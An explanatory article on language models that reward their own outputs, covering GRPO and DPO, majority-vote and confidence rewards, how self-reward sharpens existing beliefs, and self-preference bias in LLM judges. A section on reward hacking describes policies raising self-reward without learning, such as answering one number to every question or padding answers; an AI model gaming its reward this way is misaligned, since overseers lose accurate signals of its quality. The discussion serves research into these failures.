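# Self-referential reward in language models that judge their own outputs, and the use of lagged reference models

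## What does it mean for a model to supply its own reward?

Self-referential reward is a training signal that a language model, or a copy of it, computes for its own outputs. The model might grade its answers, take a vote among them, or measure how confident it was while writing them. Training then makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The score depends on what the model has already learned, whether or not it is correct. More familiar training signals come from outside the model, from human raters or programs that check results.

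### Policy, reward and one training step

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores instead of examples to copy, and a model viewed as a rule for producing outputs is called a *policy*. A *reward* is a number that rates an output, and the *scorer* is the model or rule that assigns it.

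*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides the training loop into generation, assessment and training. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch, and the scorer rates them. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, so that well-rated answers become more probable and badly rated ones less. The updated policy answers the next batch of prompts. The arithmetic of the training stage is the same whether the rewards come from a mathematician or from the model itself, because both enter it as numbers.

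The usual reason for having a model judge its own outputs is the cost of external supervision. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that every new task needs an answer, a test or a human preference to score against, and that these are expensive to produce in expert fields. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the problem goes beyond cost, because several different responses may be good and no program can check them. On problems near the limit of expert ability, human graders may themselves need a model's help to find the mistakes. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *TTRL* that large-scale annotation becomes less practical as tasks grow harder and more numerous.

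*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) makes the more ambitious argument that human ratings may limit a model to human level, so the model should learn to produce better ratings itself. The cost argument is hard to dispute, but this one also requires that a model's judgement of an answer contain information that the model did not already use in writing it.

### Two ways to turn scores into updates

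Most of the methods in this field use one of two algorithms. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and then asks whether an answer did better or worse than predicted. GRPO does away with that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

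$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is the answer's *advantage*. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below 30. The right answer is 10, but anyone who counts 1 as a prime gets 11. The policy's four answers are 10, 11, 11 and 11. A program that checks them against the stored answer gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. The update pushes the probability of 10 up and the probability of 11 down, with each wrong answer weighted about a third as much as the correct one.

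If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

GRPO also discourages large changes to the policy in two ways. The first, clipping, uses the ratio between a token's probability under the new weights and its probability under the weights that wrote the answer. Once this ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction the reward favors, moving it further does not improve the training objective. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from a chosen model, called the *KL anchor*. This penalty is optional, and *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it to encourage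 exploration.

The other algorithm is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It needs no numerical rewards during the update, only pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$: a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For any answer $y$, let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the KL anchor. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than the anchor would. Training minimises

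$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the anchor holds. At the start the policy and the anchor are usually the same model, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Say that training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, relative to the anchor, get more weight in the update.

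DPO discards the size of a preference, so it treats a pair of answers scored 5 and 1 the same as a pair scored 3 and 2. Basic DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, and Besta and colleagues note that it cannot directly explore behaviour outside that set. Self-reward methods commonly address this by having the policy write new answers during training and scoring those.

### Forms of self-reward

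Self-reward comes in several forms, and the question about primes can serve as the example for each.

In the most literal form of self-reward, the model reads one of its own answers along with grading instructions and writes a score. It might give the answer "10" a score of 3 and the answer "11" a score of 5 because the second came with a tidier explanation. Yuan and colleagues use scores from 0 to 5, and take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the chosen and rejected answers for DPO.

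Zuo and colleagues replace the missing answer key with a majority vote. Each sample that matches the model's most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. In the example, the most common answer is 11, which is wrong, so the rewards become 0, 1, 1 and 1. The advantages change sign, with −1.73 for the correct answer and +0.58 for each wrong one.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine votes with DPO and distinguish voting errors due to chance from those due to bias. A small sample may select an answer that a larger one would not, and drawing more samples reduces that error. But if the model would favour a wrong answer however many samples it drew, more votes only confirm the mistake. They observe that this bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

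Confidence rewards need neither a verdict nor a vote. They pay the model for being sure while it writes. *No Free Lunch* (2025) lists several versions, among them low entropy (little spread in the model's token probabilities) and *self-certainty*, which is the sole reward in Intuitor, the method of *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). Self-certainty measures how far the model's prediction at each position lies from the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely, and averages over the answer:

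$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a 50/50 prediction scores 0, a 90/10 prediction about 0.51 and a 99/1 prediction about 1.61. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a model that writes "1 is a prime" with high certainty scores well even though the statement is false.

A model can also supply its own reward when the correct answer comes from outside. The reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer after its own reasoning. If the correct answer is "10" and the model assigns it a probability of 0.8 after one chain of reasoning and 0.1 after another, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.1. Yang and colleagues describe this as the principle of VeriFree. A related method, RLPR, subtracts the score the answer gets without the sampled reasoning, so the reasoning gets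 little reward if the model would have guessed the answer anyway.

The last form replaces the single score with a training signal at every token. A *self-teacher* is the policy, or an older copy of it, with something extra in its prompt, such as a worked solution or feedback on a failed attempt. Given the policy's answer, it computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position. The policy then learns to match those probabilities without seeing the extra material. Suppose the policy began its list of primes with "1", at a probability of 0.6, and the self-teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives that token 0.05. The logarithm of the ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the policy's is about −2.5, so training pushes the probability of "1" down strongly at the position where the mistake occurred.

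### Who can be the scorer

The form of the reward leaves open which model computes it. A graded verdict can come from the policy as it stands now, from last week's version of it, or from an unrelated model. These are the main candidates:

| Scorer | Weights during training | Source of its standard |
|---|---|---|
| Live scorer | The policy's current weights, which change with every update | What the policy believes now |
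| Lagged copy | An older or slowly updated version of the policy | What the policy believed some time ago |
| Frozen copy | The policy at the start of training, never updated | What the policy believed before training |
| Fixed LLM judge | A language model's unchanging weights, usually a separate model's | That model's training and its grading instructions |
| External teacher | A separate, usually stronger model's weights | That model's token probabilities |
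| Checking program | None | A stored answer, a set of tests or a proof checker |

A lagged copy can follow the policy by exponential moving average (EMA), which mixes in a small share of the current weights at each step, or by periodic refresh, which overwrites the copy at intervals. Either way, the copy differs from the policy only by recent training updates, so it shares most of the policy's judgments. Whether the delay helps is debatable. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* presents scoring with the current policy as the safeguard, because a score that changes with the policy is harder to exploit.

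The boundaries between the candidates are not always clear. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, sort rewards into model-based, rule-based and self-reward. A frozen copy of the policy fits both the model-based and self-reward categories, since it comes from the policy but behaves in training like any other fixed model. Training doesn't change a checking program, but the program's accuracy depends on what people put into it, so a test suite with gaps can pass faulty code.

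### Three things called "reference"

The word *reference* is confusing in this literature because papers use it for the KL anchor, for a copy of the model that scores outputs, and for a correct answer.

The KL anchor limits how far the policy moves. In *DeepSeekMath* it is usually the model from before reinforcement learning. If the policy has doubled a token's probability relative to the anchor, the paper's estimate of the divergence at that token is about 0.19, and multiplying this by a coefficient of 0.04 gives a penalty of less than 0.01. The penalty is the same whether the token belongs to "10" or to "11". The anchor can also be recent, as in the paper's iterative version of GRPO, which resets it to the current policy at the start of each round.

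The anchor's role is a little less clear in DPO. DPO's derivation treats $\beta\, h(y)$, the scaled gap between policy and anchor, as an implicit reward. But whoever labelled the pair had already decided which answer was better, and the anchor doesn't affect that decision.

A lagged copy that grades, votes or teaches affects the reward. If its output changes from 11 to 10, the reward changes too. Some papers also call this copy the reference model, and a single frozen copy can both limit how far the policy drifts and score the policy's answers in the same training run.

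A reference answer is a target, such as the "10" in the answer key, not a model. Yang and colleagues call rewards that depend on such a target "reference-anchored."

### Reward hacking

Every scorer in the table stands in for something people want, such as correct mathematics or useful advice. *Reward hacking* is a rise in the measured reward without a rise in the quality it was meant to measure. It requires no intent. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so if a judge gives higher scores to answers padded with confident phrases, the model will tend to produce more padding. Pan and colleagues treat reward hacking as a pervasive failure of reward design and give one reason for it. As training changes the policy, its outputs move away from the examples used to train a learned scorer, which then has to extrapolate.

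A judge that misgrades one answer in twenty at random adds noise to the reward. This noise doesn't lead to reward hacking, which requires a pattern of errors that the policy can learn and repeat.

Under self-reward, a policy can very easily find some ways to earn high reward without learning the task. If it answers "1" to every question, its sampled answers always agree, so a majority-vote reward always marks them correct. If it repeats one phrase, it can predict its next token almost perfectly, so it scores highly on a confidence reward. In such a run, the reward curve climbs just as it would if the model were learning mathematics. Telling the two apart requires a measurement independent of the self-reward, such as accuracy on questions whose answers were never used in training.

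## Why does scoring its own outputs reinforce what the model already believes?

A self-referential reward tends to be highest for outputs the policy already favours, and training then makes those outputs even more probable. A short derivation for the simplest case shows how fast this happens and when it does harm.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the anchor. For a finite set of possible answers this problem has an exact solution, which Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, use to analyse how training concentrates a policy:

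$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the solution by rearranging it to $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$ and substituting this for the reward. The quantity to maximise becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice.

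Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so a bonus that every answer receives has no effect. With $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 2.7. Jia and colleagues also give the case $\beta = 0.001$, where the same gap multiplies them by $e^{1000}$. These figures describe an ideal target, which real training approaches in limited steps that clipping restricts further.

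### When the reward is the policy's own probability

Now let the reward be the logarithm of the answer's probability under the current policy $\pi_t$, and let the current policy also serve as the anchor. Since $\exp(\log \pi_t(y)/\beta)$ equals $\pi_t(y)^{1/\beta}$, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises every probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results. With $\beta = 1$ the power is 2, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely.

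The question about primes below 30 can serve as an illustration (the numbers are invented). The policy gives 11, which is wrong, a probability of 0.5. It gives the right answer, 10, a probability of 0.3, and another wrong answer, 9, a probability of 0.2. With $\beta = 1$:

| Round | 11 (wrong) | 10 (right) | 9 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
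| 2 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

The calculation never uses the correct answer. If 10 had been the policy's most likely answer at the start, the same three rounds would have raised its accuracy on this question from 50% to 98%.

A real training set contains questions of both kinds. Suppose the right answer is the model's most likely answer on 70 questions out of 100, with probability 0.5, and trails a wrong answer on the other 30, with probability 0.3. A single sample is then right 44% of the time at the start and 69% of the time after three rounds. This gain only brings single samples close to the 70% that a majority vote over many samples would have scored before training. On the other 30 questions, the chance that at least one of eight samples is right drops from 94% to 12%, because the policy now gives its most likely answer almost every time.

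The penalty strength $\beta$ changes the speed of this process. With $\beta = 0.1$, the leading answer's probability reaches 0.996 after one round, while with $\beta = 10$ the policy needs about 22 rounds to match three rounds at $\beta = 1$. A stronger penalty doesn't change where the policy ends up, because the anchor moves with the policy after each round. A frozen scorer would make the exponent grow more slowly.

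This effect is usually called *sharpening*. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the word for any process that shifts a base model towards responses with a higher self-reward.

The illustration treats each answer as a single output, but a language model can reach the same answer through many texts. Suppose the 0.5 probability of "11" is spread over 50 solutions at 0.01 each, the 0.3 for "10" over three solutions at 0.1 each, and the 0.2 for "9" over 20 solutions at 0.01 each. Squaring each text's probability and adding the results for each answer gives "10" a share of 81% after one round. A reward based on the probability of the whole text therefore strengthens the most probable text, which may not contain the most probable answer. Here this favors the correct answer, but a wrong answer with one stock justification would gain in the same way.

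### When the reward is a majority vote

Voting on final answers avoids the problem of wording, since all texts that end in "11" count together. If the vote includes many samples, the leading answer wins almost every time. It gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, which multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ each round. With $\beta = 1$ and the anchor again moving each round, the probability of the wrong answer 11 rises from 0.5 to 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953 over three rounds.

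He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1. The proof assumes that the same answer keeps the majority throughout, and that each actual update raises that answer's probability without overshooting the ideal optimum. They test both assumptions in training runs and extend the analysis to confidence rewards, which also sharpen the initial distribution. Whether sharpening helps depends on the *model prior*, their term for the degree to which the model's initial confidence agrees with correctness.

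A vote over a few samples is less predictable. In the illustration, a vote over three samples, with ties broken at random, selects 11 in 56% of cases, 10 in 27.6% and 9 in 16.4%. The right answer, 10, wins less often than its probability of 30%, while the leading answer, 11, wins more often than its 50%. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that this advantage is enough to make the policy converge to certainty on its initially most probable answer. The result holds for votes of two or more samples, provided that every answer starts with some probability and one is strictly the most probable. The proof replaces each sampled vote with its average, so it doesn't rule out a chance run of votes leading the policy to a different answer when the initial probabilities are close.

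Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives an exact formula for the average push on a question with two possible answers and three votes. If the policy gives one answer probability $p$, the push on the log-odds of that answer is proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is zero at $p = 0.5$, upward above that point and downward below it. It is 0.048 at $p = 0.6$, peaks at 0.096 near $p = 0.79$, and falls to 0.010 at $p = 0.99$. Once an answer's probability passes 0.5, it therefore rises faster at first and then slows as it approaches 1, where the samples nearly always agree and provide almost no signal that could reverse the result.

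These calculations treat each question separately, so they can't explain why some models trained on votes end up giving the same answer to every question. Ding attributes this to parameters that the questions share, such as a general bias towards a particular number. In Ding's model, each of $N$ questions has its own parameter, which receives $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from all of them. While the answers are uncertain (with probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79 for three votes), a small push on the shared parameter grows. With more questions, each question's own parameter sharpens its answer more slowly, so the shared push has more time to grow before the answers settle. Ding tested this explanation by training a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on vote rewards. Removing the shared direction prevented the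 collapse to a single answer, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

### What the guarantees for self-rewarding guarantee

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same setup but reach a much more favourable conclusion, claiming that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. They also use the current policy's log-probability as the reward and the current policy as the anchor, and they repeat the update for $T$ rounds, sampling $n$ pairs of responses in each.

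Their central quantity is the *policy condition number*, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

In the three-answer illustration, $\kappa$ starts at 2 and falls to 1.52, 1.16 and 1.02. It can be much larger for long texts. If the most likely token never has a probability above 0.9 over 100 steps, the whole response has a probability of at most 0.00003, and $\kappa$ is at least about 37,000. Fu and colleagues show that for some hard problems, a single round on such a diffuse model is likely to fail unless $n$ is very large, where failing means that the model still gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half.

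For $T$ rounds they prove the following upper bound, which omits logarithmic factors:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely response a probability below $1-\delta$. On the right side, the influence of the starting model, $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds because $q$ is less than 1. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size.

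The bound assumes that the best policy for each round lies within the class of models that training can reach. The favourite response must keep a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt and in every round, and its log-probability must stay ahead of the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$. The theorem also requires $\beta$ to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is around 0.01 for 10,000 samples. In the loss function that Fu and colleagues minimise, $\beta$ has the same role as in the formulas above (their stated objective has $1/\beta$ in its place). A $\beta$ of 0.01 therefore raises probabilities to roughly the 101st power in each round, so confidence grows quickly.

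The claim about poor starting models is weaker than it looks. Because $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The decaying term is therefore never larger than the $1/\sqrt{nc}$ term, which remains. Apart from the omitted logarithms, further rounds can improve this bound by at most a factor of two.

A more basic limitation is that $y_T^*$ is the response to which the final model gives the highest probability, whether or not it is correct. A policy that gives the wrong answer 11 a probability of 0.983 satisfies the guarantee as well as one that gives the same probability to the correct answer, 10. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they still interpret the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The result can provide that safeguard only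 if the model's most likely responses are already good.

### Shared error

When a model writes a verdict on an answer, the link between reward and probability is less direct, because the grading prompt differs from the original question and the score doesn't have to follow the answer's probability. But the same weights produce the answer and the verdict, so the judge tends to find mistakes plausible if it would make them itself. For example, a model that counts 1 as a prime when it lists the primes will probably also accept a list that begins with 1. A judge from another model family can have some of the policy's errors, but a policy that judges itself has all of them.

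*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers evidence of how this happens. It sorted pairs of responses by the difference in their *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, and measured how often each judge picked the first response. The judges' choices depended too strongly on perplexity. The pattern was the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses, so judges seem to favour familiar text even when it isn't their own. If so, rewarding a model according to its own written verdicts partly reproduces the log-probability reward from the three-answer illustration.

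### Do models really prefer their own answers?

Researchers have mostly studied shared error through *self-preference*, the tendency of a language model to rate its own outputs above those of other models. How often a judge picks its own answers is poor evidence of bias, because a strong model's answers are often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics, factual multiple-choice and programming tasks whose answers they could check. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma-2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

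The results partly support the benign explanation. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Chen, Wei and colleagues looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer over another model's, it was right 96.57% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. In pairs where the largest Qwen2.5 model's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, the factual test.

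The two percentages are consistent because they have different denominators. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct in 950 out of 1,000 such pairs, and it chooses itself in 900 of these. In the other 50, it chooses itself 43 times, or 86%. Then 900 of its 943 choices in its own favour, about 95%, are justified. Such a judge could be acceptable for ranking models. In self-training, however, the policy most needs correcting on the 50 questions it got wrong, and on 43 of those the judge prefers its own wrong answer.

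Other measurements are harder to interpret because noise can look like bias. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate three strong language models gave them. On a set of general instructions, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the opponent, the difference was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. The smallest model's figure may have little to do with self-preference. If it rarely beats the Llama model, it would appear heavily biased even if it picked winners at random, because it would give itself half of the wins. The three strong models are also an imperfect reference, since they agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

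Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen (2026) examined this problem in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by reproducing four well-known self-preference studies. They attribute 89.6% of the measured effect, on average, to the judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. Half of the experiments they re-examined lost statistical significance, though some evidence of bias remained.

More recent comparisons find that models do not consistently favour their own responses. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of responses that two stronger models had rated as equally good. It took the rate at which each model chose its own response in both presentation orders and subtracted the rate at which it chose a given response when both came from other models. The difference was highest for LongCat-Flash-Chat, at +0.307 (0.741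 minus 0.434), and lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to zero. Because language models decided which responses were equally good, part of the spread may reflect those two models' own preferences.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. Each model then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but the advantage shrank to 0.003 points after adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness and excluding two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Labelling a selection as the judge's own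 instead of another model's had a clearer effect, raising its average score by about 0.4 points regardless of which model had made it.

Most of this matters less for self-reward than it might seem, because the judge in these experiments chooses between its own answer and another model's, while in self-training all the candidates usually come from the policy. If the judge adds 0.4 points to every answer that carries its own label, GRPO subtracts the bonus along with the group mean, and DPO still selects the same best and worst answers. A preference for the policy's typical answers over its unusual ones does affect training. The perplexity result is directly relevant to this preference. So is the 86% figure, because the judges in that experiment wrote their answers by taking the most probable token at each step, which made each answer close to the judge's default. A study that compared common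 wrong samples with rare right samples from the same model would be a closer test.

### Where checking is easier than producing

The formula for the best policy also shows when the judge's verdicts can correct an error. Suppose the judge accepts the right answer with probability $a$ and a given wrong answer with probability $b$, and that acceptance earns a reward of 1. On average, each round multiplies the odds of the right answer against that wrong one by $\exp((a-b)/\beta)$. This factor doesn't depend on which answer the policy currently prefers, so if the judge accepts the right answer more often than the wrong one, the right answer can become the more likely of the two even if it started out less likely.

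In the primes example, if the judge accepts 10 with probability 0.8 and each wrong answer with probability 0.3, and $\beta$ stays at 1, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.3 to 0.414, then 0.538, then 0.658. If the judge also counts 1 as prime, and accepts 11 with probability 0.8 and the other two answers with probability 0.3, the probability of the wrong answer 11 rises from 0.5 to 0.622, then 0.731, then 0.818. A judge with high overall accuracy can still reinforce a wrong answer, because $a$ and $b$ can differ between questions. With a live scorer, they can also change during training.

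So a verdict is most useful when a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 requires searching through possible divisors, but checking that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes a single multiplication. He and colleagues distinguish rewards that exploit this kind of asymmetry from those based on confidence or agreement, so they class self-verification as an *external* reward even though the model itself does the checking. That label is fair to the extent that the check depends on arithmetic or the structure of the problem, but misleading if the judge only reads the solution and forms an impression.

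*Self-Improvement in Language Models* uses the term *hidden knowledge* for a related advantage, in which a model's self-reward can correlate with quality even though responses with a high self-reward are hard to generate. This can happen even when the reward is just the probability the model assigns to a response. Suppose a model begins a solution with step X at a probability of 0.6 or step Y at 0.4. After X, it splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete solution has a probability of 0.3. After Y, only one continuation is possible, so the complete solution has a probability of 0.4. Choosing the most probable step each time leads to X and misses the most probable solution. Sharpening on complete solutions would make the Y solution the usual output, which is an improvement if that solution is correct.

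A model's reasoning steps may contain information that its final answer does not. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly a model favoured each candidate answer at successive points in its reasoning. In correct solutions, the model tended to settle early on the answer it eventually gave, while in incorrect ones it wavered for longer. A reward based on this pattern can separate a lucky guess from a steady derivation, which a vote on final answers cannot do. It helps less with confident misconceptions, since a model that is sure 1 is prime may settle early on a wrong answer.

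Judges are also less likely to defend their own wrong answers when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, as Chen, Wei and colleagues found in their experiments. Models trained to reason at length defended them least, but these were separately trained models, so their additional training may explain part of the improvement. The reduction was larger in mathematics and programming than on factual questions, possibly because a judge can find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, whereas further reasoning doesn't supply a fact that the model never learned.

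Checking answers also has a limited advantage over producing them because models that are better at one tend to be better at the other. Across the eleven judges, the correlation between accuracy at solving problems and accuracy at judging solutions was 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 on factual questions and 0.899 in programming. A model that is weak in a subject will therefore often be a weak judge of it too, and its verdicts are likely to be least reliable on the subjects where the policy has most to learn.

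## How much can a model gain from its own verdicts before training fails?

Despite these limits, models in published runs have often gained a lot from their own verdicts at first, in some cases about as much as from correct answers. Several lost those gains when training continued.

### Two rounds of written verdicts

The best-known experiment with written verdicts dates from 2024. Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model wrote the grades in those examples, and the researchers kept the ones that agreed with human rankings. They then repeated the following loop:

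1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, and the average becomes its score.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

The paper counts three iterations, but the first is fine-tuning on human data. Only the second and third, which used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs, rely on the model's own verdicts. In each of these, all the scoring takes place before the model is updated, so the scorer changes between iterations but not within one.

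The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate rose from 9.94% after fine-tuning to 15.38% after one round of self-reward and 20.44% after two. Its judging also improved slightly, with agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rising from 78.7% after fine-tuning to 81.7% after the second round. The grading examples used in fine-tuning had a much larger effect on judging. A model fine-tuned without them agreed with the human rankings on only 65.1% of pairs.

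These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the answers improved. GPT-4 may reward the same superficial features as the model's own judge, and the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds. In a useful but small check, Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of hard science questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

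The training also had an outside check. Every 200 steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the latest answers with earlier ones, and the researchers used the comparison to decide when to stop. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what happens when a model judges itself for a long time without supervision.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests that self-rewarding training is likely to stall because DPO on answers trains the model to write better answers but doesn't directly improve its grading. Once the model produces answers that it can't tell apart as a judge, further training either achieves little or exploits the judge's mistakes. The paper proposes having the same model also act as a *meta-judge* that compares its own verdicts, and training on those comparisons too.

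For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and grades each one 11 times. The method picks the answer whose grades vary most, and the meta-judge compares the verdicts on it two at a time, in both orders. The best and worst verdicts form a DPO pair, as do the best and worst answers. To keep answers from growing longer, the method uses the shortest answer with a score near the top as the chosen one. If scores run from 1 to 5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, any answer scoring at least 4.6 is eligible.

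The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of 22.92% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for answer length. Fine-tuning on the grading examples raised this to 25.47%. Four rounds of self-reward followed, with and without training on verdicts:

| Round | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
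| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

The model trained only on answers gained just 0.6 points in the last round, which fits the idea that an untrained judge saturates, but the evidence is thin. The advantage of training on verdicts was 2.3 points after round 2, 0.6 after round 3 and 4.0 after round 4, even though the method trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Some of that variation could be noise.

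The meta-judge also has the same weights as the judge, so it can help with careless or inconsistent grading but probably not with errors that the model makes consistently.

### Longer training with majority votes

Both of these experiments ended before any obvious failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, for hundreds of steps with a majority-vote reward, a method they call Self-Rewarded Training. At each step, the model answered each of 16 problems 32 times. The current policy supplied every vote, so this is a live scorer. For comparison, they ran the same training with rewards based on the correct answers.

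The vote-trained policy was trained on three sets of mathematics problems and tested on competition problems outside those sets. Its peak accuracy was about twice the base model's, whichever set it trained on. When it trained on either of two of the sets, MATH (12,000 problems) and 919 past problems from the AIME competition, its peak accuracy roughly matched the best achieved by training with correct answers.

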